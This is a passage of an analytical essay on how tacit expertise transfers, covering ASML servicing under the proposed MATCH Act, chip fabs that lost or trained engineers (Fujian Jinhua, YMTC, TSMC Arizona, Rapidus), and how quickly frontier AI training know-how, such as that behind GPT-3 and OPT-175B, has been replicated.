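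ASML's field engineers still service its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so stopping that service would be a useful test of how far a finished product depends on the people who made it. The owner would still have the machine, the manuals and trained operators, and would lose only ASML's continuing help.

### The MATCH Act

A bill in the American Congress could bring about that test. An American rule of October 2022 limited what American staff could do in Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still service many of their machines there. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls as strict as America's. The American government could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If the allies still had not adopted such controls, it would have to impose its own on their companies.

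The draft covers every immersion scanner, whatever its precision. It would require a licence for any servicing at factories in China that make advanced chips, and at any site belonging to certain Chinese companies. The government would have a policy of refusing those licences. Existing foreign-owned factories would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains how the United States would apply these rules to a Dutch company. All these tools rely to some extent on American technology, so the United States would claim the right to restrict them. If a company disobeyed, the United States could cut off its access to that technology, fine it or even seize its assets.

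The draft defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting, adjustments to the factory's process and the transfer of "industry best practices for maintenance", in person or remotely. Several of these involve no parts, so whoever wrote the list evidently thought that advice from an ASML engineer by telephone could matter as much as spare parts. This fits what Collins found about builders of the TEA laser.

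The bill has changed considerably since then and is not yet law. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that it was introduced in the House on 2 April and that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. Shortly before that vote, TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cited a Reuters report that lawmakers had scaled the bill back but kept the nationwide restriction on immersion scanners. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that by July it was one of three measures on China that lawmakers were moving to put in the annual defence bill. This improved its chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

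Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that negotiators had softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the proposal.

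The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which a spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. He may be right, but ASML has a lot to lose from such limits. China will provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

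### What would happen to the machines without ASML

A scanner would keep working at first after its last ASML engineer left, because the factory's own staff could operate it and handle routine maintenance. The first problems would probably be small errors in alignment and focus, which lower the yield before they stop production. Harder faults would follow. ASML's local engineers now refer a few faults to colleagues elsewhere, who may have seen the same thing in another factory. Chinese staff would have nobody to call about these faults, even if they became as good as the local engineers.

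Parts would run out too. In a DUV machine, the chamber of the laser that makes the light wears out and has to be replaced regularly. When the spares are gone, owners can buy smuggled parts, pay a local company to copy them, or strip some machines to keep the others going. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after 1979 in these ways. How long a fleet of scanners would last depends on what share of the remaining machines the owners have to strip each year. About 207 of the 350 would be left after five years if that share were one in ten, and about 59 if it were three in ten. There is no public figure for the real rate, and local copies of the parts would lower it over time.

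EUV machines would probably fail sooner. There are fewer of them, their parts are harder to copy, and the mirrors that collect their light wear out. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. If ASML's workforce broke up, these three companies would face the same problem with their EUV machines, although they could hire ASML's engineers and Zeiss might still be making mirrors.

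@lithos_graphein thinks it would badly backfire if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China. A Chinese toolmaker could then service the whole fleet, take machines apart freely and read the data they generate. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories that run the machines can't see it. The author believes the data would show China how to build its own immersion scanners, and that its progress would otherwise be slow.

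This objection, though anonymous, deserves more attention than it has had. Chinese teams are already dismantling ASML components, so being free to dismantle more would help only to a limited extent. Data from hundreds of machines in daily use would be more valuable because it records how they drift and fail. Gilli and colleagues say a captured machine can't provide that experience. But China would still have to access and interpret the data without the people who designed the system, which would take years, and the machines would be wearing out in the meantime.

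The softened rule would let the American government approve some servicing and refuse the rest. That would make it a less informative test of how much the machines depend on people than a complete ban. Even a complete ban would leave some doubt, because the machines would lose ASML's engineers and its spare parts at the same time.

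## Chip factories that lost their engineers or started with new ones

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, in which machines from many suppliers lay thin films on the wafer, pattern them with lithography, etch parts of them away, and clean and measure the result. The fab's own engineers have to make all these steps work together. Two Chinese memory makers, one in 2018 and the other in 2022, suddenly lost many of the outsiders who had been helping their engineers do this. TSMC in Arizona and a new company in Japan have tried starting advanced fabs with many staff who had never run the process before.

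### How engineers raise the yield

Small losses at each step can ruin most of a fab's output. If each of a thousand steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would work (0.999^1000), compared with 90% if each step spoiled one in ten thousand. Real faults are less evenly spread, so engineers spend much of their time finding the few steps that cause most of the losses. TSMC's *YED*, an advertisement for engineers in Arizona, describes a department responsible for reducing defects, improving yield and inspecting wafers better.

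Steps also affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may look fine at first but cause a fault many steps later, when an etch stops just short of the layer below. Engineers may not discover the fault until they test the finished chip. A wafer takes about three months to go through an advanced fab, so they can complete only about four rounds of full-length experiments a year, with each round building on the last. They can run many wafers at once and test a short stretch of the process in days, but more money does little to shorten the full cycle.

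People learn this work mostly by doing it. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that fabs often have more trouble finding people with job-specific skills and keeping them in demanding working conditions than they do with a shortage of formal education.

### Intel's "Copy Exactly!"

Intel discovered how much of this skill was missing from its documents when it moved processes from its development line to its factories. At first, engineers used each move to make improvements, such as buying newer machines or changing a recipe. For chips with one-micron features, the second and third factories made many such changes and then needed months of emergency work to catch up with the first. In the next generation, the factories' yields took about a year to match, as each factory went through the same learning curve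 by itself.

Intel's solution was "Copy Exactly!", a practice that China Daily's *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006) dates to the mid-1980s. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk at Stanford, the Intel leader who imposed it recalls that someone at a meeting of 21 people asked whether they would get to vote, and was told that they would but that the boss had 22 votes. Intel's factories had the same machines and recipes, and even the same paint, tiles and air conditioning. Many engineers disliked being unable to adjust anything locally.

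Intel's engineers copied even the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them, because they had learned that they couldn't tell in advance which details mattered. As features shrank, air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water began to affect the chips. In one case the length of a cooling hose caused a disaster. Nobody would put the length of a hose in a specification until it had caused a failure. Copying everything passes on such details without anyone having to notice them first, so it can transfer what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. The makers of Fogbank would probably have kept the impurity they needed if they had still had the old production line to copy this way.

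Copying also makes faults easier to trace. If an engineer has changed twenty things about a process and it fails, there are twenty possible causes to check, plus 190 pairs of changes that might cause trouble only in combination. Changing two things leaves only two possible causes and one pair. During one transfer, Intel's engineers needed only a week to trace a subtle fault in the chips' metal lines to a typing error in a recipe. They compared the old and new production lines at every level, from gas flows to finished chips, and had to find the cause of any difference. Intel told them not to compensate by adjusting something else, because that might harm a property nobody was measuring.

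New factories that followed the practice matched the parent line's yield from their first wafers. This is good evidence that much of a fab's tacit knowledge is built into its equipment and settings, and can remain there after the engineers leave. But the method needs a working original, and engineers from both sites had to inspect both lines. Copying also doesn't help develop the next process, which requires changes. Intel's ten-nanometre process ran years late in the 2010s and the company lost its lead to TSMC, even though its workforce had not dispersed. If the world's chip engineers did disperse, it would matter a great deal whether at least one leading-edge fab kept running.

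### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

The Chinese company Fujian Jinhua, founded in February 2016 to make DRAM, lost its foreign helpers less than three years later. By then it had built a $6 billion plant in Jinjiang. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report, describes a staff of about 1,000 and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. Jinhua was within months of its deadline for starting full production of about 60,000 wafers a month. The Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) was developing the memory technology with it, and engineers from ASML and the American toolmaker KLA-Tencor were advising on the factory floor.

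The American memory maker Micron accused UMC and Jinhua of stealing its trade secrets. It alleged that UMC hired people from a company Micron had bought, then passed the technology to Jinhua. The US government restricted exports to Jinhua from 30 October 2018. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) justifies the restriction partly by the threat that the plant's output would pose to American memory suppliers.

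Staff from Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, left on the day of the announcement. KLA-Tencor and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML's staff left within days, abandoning their work on a second production line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. According to Caixin Global, many Jinhua employees found out that the foreign engineers were leaving only after the engineers had gone.

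The pilot line did not stop at once. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported early in 2019 that production would halt by March because Jinhua was running out of imported materials. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers whom UMC had sent were back in Taiwan, and UMC had dissolved the team developing the memory. (UMC had earlier described the number it sent as small.)

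Jinhua could therefore run its pilot line for about four months without the toolmakers' engineers, and the line was about to stop for lack of materials. Four months is too short to show whether the company's own staff could have maintained the machines for years. The expansion stopped immediately, but Jinhua lacked both the machines for it and the people to install them, and either loss alone would have stopped it. Losing UMC's engineers probably did the most lasting damage, because they had been developing the process and an export licence for materials would not have brought them back.

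Jinhua recovered slowly. TrendForce's *Chinese Memory Makers, Led by CXMT, Advance in the DRAM Market* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that Jinhua was making small batches of low-grade DRAM with support from Huawei. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (October 2025) described a Jinhua chip made with a 25-nanometre process, a stage the leading memory makers had reached more than a decade earlier. The gap in production was at most six years and may have been much shorter, but Jinhua still hadn't become the large manufacturer it expected to be in 2019.

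An American court cleared Jinhua of economic espionage and other criminal charges in February 2024 (Caixin Global, *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case*, 2024), more than five years after the company's partners had left.

### YMTC and the rule of October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, was in a much stronger position when its turn came. It makes NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. NAND makers fit more data onto a chip by stacking more layers of memory cells. YMTC had been mass-producing 64-layer chips since 2019, and by 2022 it was preparing a generation with about 200 layers.

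The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) interrupted this. The rule restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and, unusually, the help that American citizens and permanent residents could give Chinese fabs. It applied to NAND with 128 layers or more, which included YMTC's advanced production.

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff from YMTC within days. KLA and Lam together pulled out dozens of support staff and paused tool upgrades, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. ASML told its American employees to stop helping any customer in China. YMTC also lost some of its own staff. Euronews' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) relays a Financial Times report that the company had asked Americans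 in important technical posts to go. Some of those who left had been key to its NAND breakthroughs, according to Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*.

YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks. One person familiar with the matter expected this stock to keep some lines running, according to TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* suggested that installing the equipment would be a bigger problem, because the toolmakers' staff could no longer do that or replace faulty components. Nobody outside YMTC knew whether its own engineers could do this work. Tom's Hardware warned that the company might sooner or later have to cut production.

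In December 2022 the US government also put YMTC on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. YMTC then laid off several hundred of its roughly 6,000 staff, though a glut was hurting every memory maker at the time. eeNews Europe's *YMTC laying off 10% of workforce* cites TrendForce's speculation that the restrictions could bring the company close to collapse within a couple of years.

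YMTC survived, and its share of the world market grew from under 1% in 2020 to more than 5% by 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports that the company's growth faltered in the second half of 2023 and attributes this to the ban on American equipment, which prevented it from expanding its fabs. If that is right, the lack of new tools hurt YMTC more than the loss of the foreign engineers, who had left most of a year earlier.

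Replacing the tools also lowered production quality for a time. TechInsights took apart a later YMTC chip and found about 70 fewer layers than in the previous generation, which had 232. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* suggests that the company simplified the chip because immature Chinese equipment gave lower yields. The design was more advanced in other respects, and it stored nearly as much data per square millimetre as the best chips of the time. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (September 2024) also reported more defects and lower yields in chips made with Chinese tools, although YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam for some key machines.

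By 2025 YMTC was mass-producing a chip with 294 total layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions*. So it took a little over two years to pass the point it had reached when the foreigners left. In the second quarter of 2026 YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND, more than every company except Samsung and SK hynix. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* (2026) attributes part of this rise to competitors turning to more profitable products, and YMTC was only fifth by revenue. Its third fab, due to start production in late 2026, had exceeded the Chinese government's target of 50% domestic equipment.

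YMTC probably did better than Jinhua mainly because it had thousands of its own engineers and had run its own process for several years. The outsiders had been improving a process that already worked. YMTC also had a stock of parts, and Chinese toolmakers could offer more by 2022 than in 2018. Two companies are too few to separate these causes. YMTC also never lost most of its staff, so we can't tell from its case how a fab would manage if its own engineers left and only the machines remained.

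### TSMC's fab in Arizona

TSMC had to teach its process to a new workforce in Arizona while its own experts were still available. It began building its first fab there in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, announced a delay to 2025 and said there were not enough workers with the specialized skills needed to install equipment in an advanced fab, as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. The region already had chip workers, since Intel had run advanced fabs in the Phoenix area for decades.

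TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the local workers. Quartz's *TSMC blamed a lack of skilled US workers for delays* mentions a Nikkei Asia report that more than 500 people were going to help set up the equipment. American recruits had also gone to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to learn in working fabs. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) describes further trouble over safety and management, and TSMC did not reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023.

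Once the machines were in place, the yield was good. Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that it was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). TSMC was due to receive $6.6 billion from the American government, so it had a reason to publicise good results, and it has not published the figures behind the comparison. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said more cautiously that key measures in Arizona were approaching the level of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan (Wang and Kuo, 2026, *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*), though he may have been including measures other than yield, such as speed or cost.

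The first fab started operations in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. The table shows how each fab's schedule has changed. N5 to N2 are successive TSMC processes, and those with smaller numbers are more advanced.

| Arizona fab | Process | Early target | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N5 and N4 | 2024 | Started in the last quarter of 2024 |
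| Second | N3 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and beyond | By the end of the decade | By 2030 |

TSMC had postponed its second Arizona fab to 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that it then brought the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner. TSMC's Arizona operation made a profit of about NT$17 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to TrendForce.

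Most of the delay therefore came from constructing and equipping the building. Learning to make chips in it added relatively little, partly because the N5 process had been in volume production in Taiwan since 2020, so TSMC's engineers had already found most of the faults and Arizona could copy the settings. An economics commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) similarly argues that TSMC's success could be repeated elsewhere if new plants can build on the Taiwanese parent's experience. The teams that develop TSMC's new processes are mostly in Taiwan, so if the Arizona fab were cut off from them by war, it could probably keep making its existing chips for a while but would struggle to develop better ones.

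### Rapidus and the return to the leading edge in Japan

Rapidus has no parent fab to copy. Japan once led the world in memory chips, but Japanese companies stopped developing new logic processes at around the 40-nanometre generation. Rapidus was founded in August 2022, with money from the government and eight large Japanese companies, to go straight from there to two nanometres, the newest generation. Skipping the generations in between saves time, but it also means that nobody at the company learned from the failures that came with developing them.

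IBM agreed in December 2022 to supply Rapidus with the missing technology. It had made a two-nanometre test chip at its research centre in Albany, New York, in 2021. About 150 Rapidus engineers, many of them veterans of Japan's older chip industry, have worked there alongside IBM's, which teaches them far more than documents would. But IBM handed its last chip factories to another company, GlobalFoundries, in 2015. Its researchers know how to make this kind of transistor work, while TSMC and Samsung have most of the experience of making millions of such chips with a high yield.

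Rapidus has kept to its schedule so far. It began building a fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024, and started its pilot line in April 2025. That July, just under three years after the company was founded, it announced that it had made working two-nanometre transistors on the line. For 2026, it planned to give early customers the data they need to design chips for its process and to prepare for volume production in 2027.

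The prototype shows that a country can return to the leading edge of chipmaking fairly quickly after missing more than a decade, at least when others still have the technology and are willing to sell the machines and teach the engineers. It is little evidence of what yield Rapidus can achieve. Samsung had decades of continuous experience when it began making chips with a similar type of transistor in 2022, yet it reportedly struggled with low yields for years. Even if Rapidus starts volume production in 2027, it will be about two years behind TSMC, and it could take considerably longer to produce chips at a price customers will accept.

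TSMC's second Japanese fab offers a comparison. Wei said in remarks that SemiWiki reproduces that it would use a three-nanometre process, with volume production in 2028. The two fabs will start at nearly the same time in the same country. If TSMC's reaches a good yield much sooner, having a working factory to copy is probably a large part of the reason, though its process is also easier.

### What Liang Mong-song took with him

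Liang Mong-song could offer his new employers only what he and the colleagues around him knew, without a parent fab or a research agreement. He spent about 17 years at TSMC, where he was a senior figure in process development, and left in 2009. He taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011, when it was behind TSMC in making chips for other companies. Around the start of 2015, Samsung began volume production of 14-nanometre chips with a new, fin-shaped transistor, some months before TSMC had its equivalent ready.

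TSMC sued Liang for passing on its secrets. In August 2015 Taiwan's supreme court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. TSMC's engineers thought Samsung's recent processes had come to resemble their own. They were not neutral, but the court order suggests that the judges took the risk of leaks seriously. By then Samsung's process was already in production, so the order could not undo whatever Liang had contributed to it.

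Liang became joint chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in October 2017, when it was having difficulty with its 28-nanometre chips. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, and TechInsights later found that it had been shipping a simple seven-nanometre chip for mining Bitcoin since about July 2021. Liang offered to resign in December 2020 but stayed on. In his letter offering to resign, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed the technology from 28 to seven nanometres in about three years, and that this would take other companies ten years or more.

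The comparison in the letter is too generous. TSMC took under seven years to go from 28 nm to 7 nm in volume production. SMIC took about six, counting from its first sales of 28 nm chips in 2015. Even so, SMIC moved much faster after Liang arrived than before, and did so without EUV machines.

It's impossible to know how much of this to credit to one person. Samsung and SMIC already had working fabs, a great deal of money and thousands of capable engineers, and SMIC had been hiring from TSMC since it was founded in 2000. A leader like Liang can plausibly judge which of several approaches will work, so that the other engineers don't spend years on the wrong ones. He could not have made chips with this knowledge alone. The more than 200 UMC engineers who left Jinhua also had useful skills, but after they went home there was no functioning team in Jinjiang for someone like Liang to direct.

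### How chipmakers get expertise from abroad

These cases fit an explanation that economists have tried to test with prices. Goldberg and colleagues could not observe how knowledge travelled in their earlier work on how contract chipmakers learn from foreign production. Goldberg, Juhász, Lo Forte and Thurk take up that question in an October 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Chipmaking expertise crosses borders through suppliers, engineers and investment*, Nordqvist (2026) reports their view that companies usually have to arrange the transfer of knowledge, which does not spread automatically to anyone who opens a fab nearby.

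One way chipmaking knowledge spreads between companies is through toolmakers. A toolmaker understands its machine's controls, and the chipmaker knows which faults appear when the machine runs as part of a whole process. Together they can make improvements that neither would easily find alone, and the toolmaker takes some of what it has learned to its next customer. Knowledge also moves when engineers change jobs, as Liang did, and when companies build fabs abroad, as TSMC did in Arizona.

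The paper combines industry history with a statistical model like the one in the earlier work, using 17,089 survey responses about wafer purchases. It again finds that learning from other countries contributes a good deal, especially for latecomers to a technology.

The survey did not record who trained whom or which engineers moved, so the evidence that knowledge passed through particular relationships comes mainly from the historical part of the paper. The model estimates learning from changes in price, which requires assumptions about costs and manufacturers' profit margins. The data leave out memory chips, so they do not cover Jinhua or YMTC, and they end in 2019, before the American rule of October 2022.

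If the paper is right, restrictions on visits, training and technical help should slow a country's progress even when it can still buy some of the machines. The paper accepts that a government may consider the security benefit worth the economic cost. A fab that loses its staff could also recover part of their skill from its suppliers, if they are still in business and willing to help. Jinhua's suppliers left along with everyone else, and a treaty that closed fabs and toolmakers together would have a similar effect everywhere at once.

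YMTC lost much of its foreign help but has since built similar relationships with Chinese toolmakers. TechNode lists AMEC, Naura and Piotech among those now handling major parts of YMTC's production. When YMTC's engineers work out with Naura why a machine is spoiling wafers, Naura can use the answer at the next Chinese fab that buys the same machine.

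## Training frontier models when the people move or start afresh

A chip factory that loses its engineers still has their settings in its machines, and it may be able to get help from the companies that made those machines. A company that trains AI models has less of this kind of support, because most of its equipment is chips that its rivals can also buy. But AI researchers publish a great deal and change employers so often that rivals soon learn much of what a company's staff know. Since 2020, several teams have tried to copy a leading model or have left one laboratory to start another. Their results give some idea of how hard it is to replace a laboratory's expertise.

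### What papers, code and weights leave out

Much of the knowledge needed to train a large language model is public. Papers explain the main methods of pre-training and post-training, as well as the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models. Free software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits the work across thousands of chips. Some companies, most of them Chinese, also publish their models' weights, which reveal each model's size and structure.

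A model's weights don't show what text it was trained on, and even companies that release weights usually keep their mix of data secret. Papers seldom describe the experiments that failed, how staff rescued a failing training run, or why they trusted one result from a small model and ignored another. They also leave out how to organise hundreds of people to produce a single model. Companies deliberately keep some of this knowledge secret, and the rest is judgement that their staff may never have tried to write down.

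### The OPT-175B logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that was meant to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier but never released. Meta published more than most developers, including a paper, the code and the 114-page logbook its engineers had kept during training.

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes from a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take about 33 days of continuous running, which left two months to prepare.

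Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) had to choose their data first. In *OPT*, they took much of the text from a public collection called the Pile. They dropped some parts because these made a trial model with 1.3 billion weights unstable, and others because they "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". A reader can copy that selection but can't learn from it how to judge a different collection. *OPT* also warns that the Pile is full of duplicate documents, and that kind of advice is easy to pass on in writing.

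Preparation went badly, with about ten false starts in the first month. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, explains that a bug in the code for dividing calculations among chips had wasted some of the early trials. Settings that had worked for smaller models did not always suit the large one. But larger models were not always harder to train. Teague reports that a model with 66 billion weights was less stable than the one with 175 billion. Many of the worst problems were hard to reproduce at a smaller scale, so the engineers could not practise solving them cheaply.

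Once the main run began, the engineers' hardest job was to rescue it when it went wrong. During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It should fall steadily, but sometimes it shot up and did not come back down. The engineers then resumed training from a saved copy of the model with a smaller step size, so that each round changed the weights less.

The team also had to decide which saved copy of the model to restart from. Zhang and colleagues noticed that two other measurements tended to go wrong along with the loss. One was a scaling factor that stops very small numbers from being lost to rounding, and the other was the size of the signals in the model's last layer. They learned to restart from a point where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals soon shrank. Anyone can now follow that rule, but the team found it only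 after several failures. Other ideas did not work. For example, the engineers tried a simpler training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress and they changed back.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so about 33 days' worth of computing took 63 days. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, and at that rate the extra 30 days cost about $1.8 million.

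The team had no formal procedure for choosing what to try next and mostly settled it by argument. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* points out that the engineers recorded each experiment's purpose as well as its result, because a graph of the loss can't show why somebody changed a setting. This makes the logbook far more useful than the paper alone, but another team still can't learn from it how to weigh similar evidence on different machines.

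### How much of the craft people have since written down

Software now does some of what the OPT engineers did by hand. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, there were 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and software handled about 99% of them. Meta had turned much of its engineers' skill at recovery into code that the company keeps when they leave.

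Public teaching has improved too. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists training logbooks from several projects and calls them one of the best sources for learning to deal with instability. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, has published a retrospective on a run in which it changed its chips, batch size and training schedule partway through. In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught a course on pre-training, based on lessons from runs on its supercomputers, for people who were familiar with large computers but might never have trained a language model.

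Most of this concerns models well below the frontier. OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5, released in 2025, shows that training at a new scale again takes much trial and error. According to Timewell, a Japanese company that summarised a discussion among GPT-4.5's developers, OpenAI began large trial runs a year before the real one. The team started from GPT-4's design and added changes one at a time, because changes that improve small models often have no effect on large ones or make them worse. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking experiments, describes a rare bug in a basic function for adding numbers. The bug corrupted results without warning and took a lot of work to find.

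OpenAI needed hundreds of people to build GPT-4.5, but that work made GPT-4 much easier to repeat. Alex Paino, who led pre-training for GPT-4.5, guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4.

In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published on Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert gives a similar example from post-training. More than 20 people worked on Tülu 3, an open project that ran from July to November 2024 and evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models. Lambert thinks two to four engineers could now apply its methods. As a rule of thumb, he estimates that advancing the frontier costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work. He also found that results from small models carried over well to large ones, so judging small experiments may be less of an obstacle in post-training than in pre-training.

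### How GPT-3's capabilities spread

The most thorough history of such copying is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier completed in late 2022. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but did not disclose it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, published 23 months after GPT-3, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and share the result. By Cottier's best guesses, the copy cost much less than the original.

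| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team, including people who tested the model | 25 | 11 |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |

The project took 78 days, so the skill took far less than 23 months to acquire. About four of those months passed between the end of training and publication. For most of the rest, nobody with enough money and experience had decided to take on the project.

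Cottier concludes that access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers in general, and that finding people with the right expertise came second. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Salaries don't reflect how hard it was to find these people, so the ratio probably understates how much their expertise mattered. Data cost relatively little, and most of the ideas were public.

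DeepMind and Google had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they were delayed mainly because they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. DeepMind was already following large language models. Google was following them less closely and took about 18 months to beat GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, understood the opportunity early and set out to copy GPT-3. It got free computing from a cloud company but only managed to train a model with 20 billion weights.

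Cottier also estimated how far money can make up for a lack of skill. His model amounts to

Q = B × U / (K × D × C)

Q is the amount of computation in the final training run, and B is the project's whole computing budget. U is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by the computing in the final run, so if K is 5, four-fifths of the project's computing goes on trials, failures and tests. C is the normal rental price of one unit of computation at top speed, and D is the fraction of that price the team pays. A skilled team has a higher U and a lower K, and a company with its own chips has a lower D.

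At 2022 prices, copying GPT-3 for $1 million required U/(K × D) to be at least about 0.82. A company could just manage this if it ran its chips at half their top speed, spent at least half its computing on the final run, and owned the chips, which gives 0.5/(2 × 0.3), or 0.83. Only a few of the best laboratories could do that. With $10 million, 0.082 was enough. A team could reach that by running rented chips at 30% of their top speed, even if it spent four-fifths of its computing on trial and error. Cottier thought four people with two years' relevant experience between them could do it.

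He was only 70% confident that this was roughly right, and the model is very simple. But it suggests that a budget ten times larger could make up for lacking the skill of the world's best laboratories, at least for an AI model that was already two years old.

Cottier's figures also imply that K was about 4 for GPT-3 and 3.5 for OPT-175B. If so, Meta spent nearly as large a share of its computing on trial and error as OpenAI had, even though it knew that GPT-3 worked and had most of the recipe. OPT-175B cost less than GPT-3 mostly because chips had improved. The cost estimates are too uncertain to draw conclusions from the difference between 4 and 3.5, but Meta clearly still had to learn a lot for itself.

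### AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models

Later copies appeared faster. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any rival, but did not publish the details until July 2021. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reports that a small academic team released its own program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. The academics knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not its exact structure or how DeepMind had trained it. Their program scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the computing.

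Outsiders therefore closed most of the gap with DeepMind in seven months. They already had experience, since the same laboratory had come second to DeepMind in the 2020 contest.

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI hid most of those steps from users and did not publish its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

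Counting from the release makes the copying look faster than it was. OpenAI apparently had some form of the technique by November 2023, and R1 came about 14 months later. But DeepSeek may have started in earnest only once it knew the technique worked. Collins found that knowing a measurement was possible helped the physicists in Glasgow repeat it, and the same seems true of AI.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are

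Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025.

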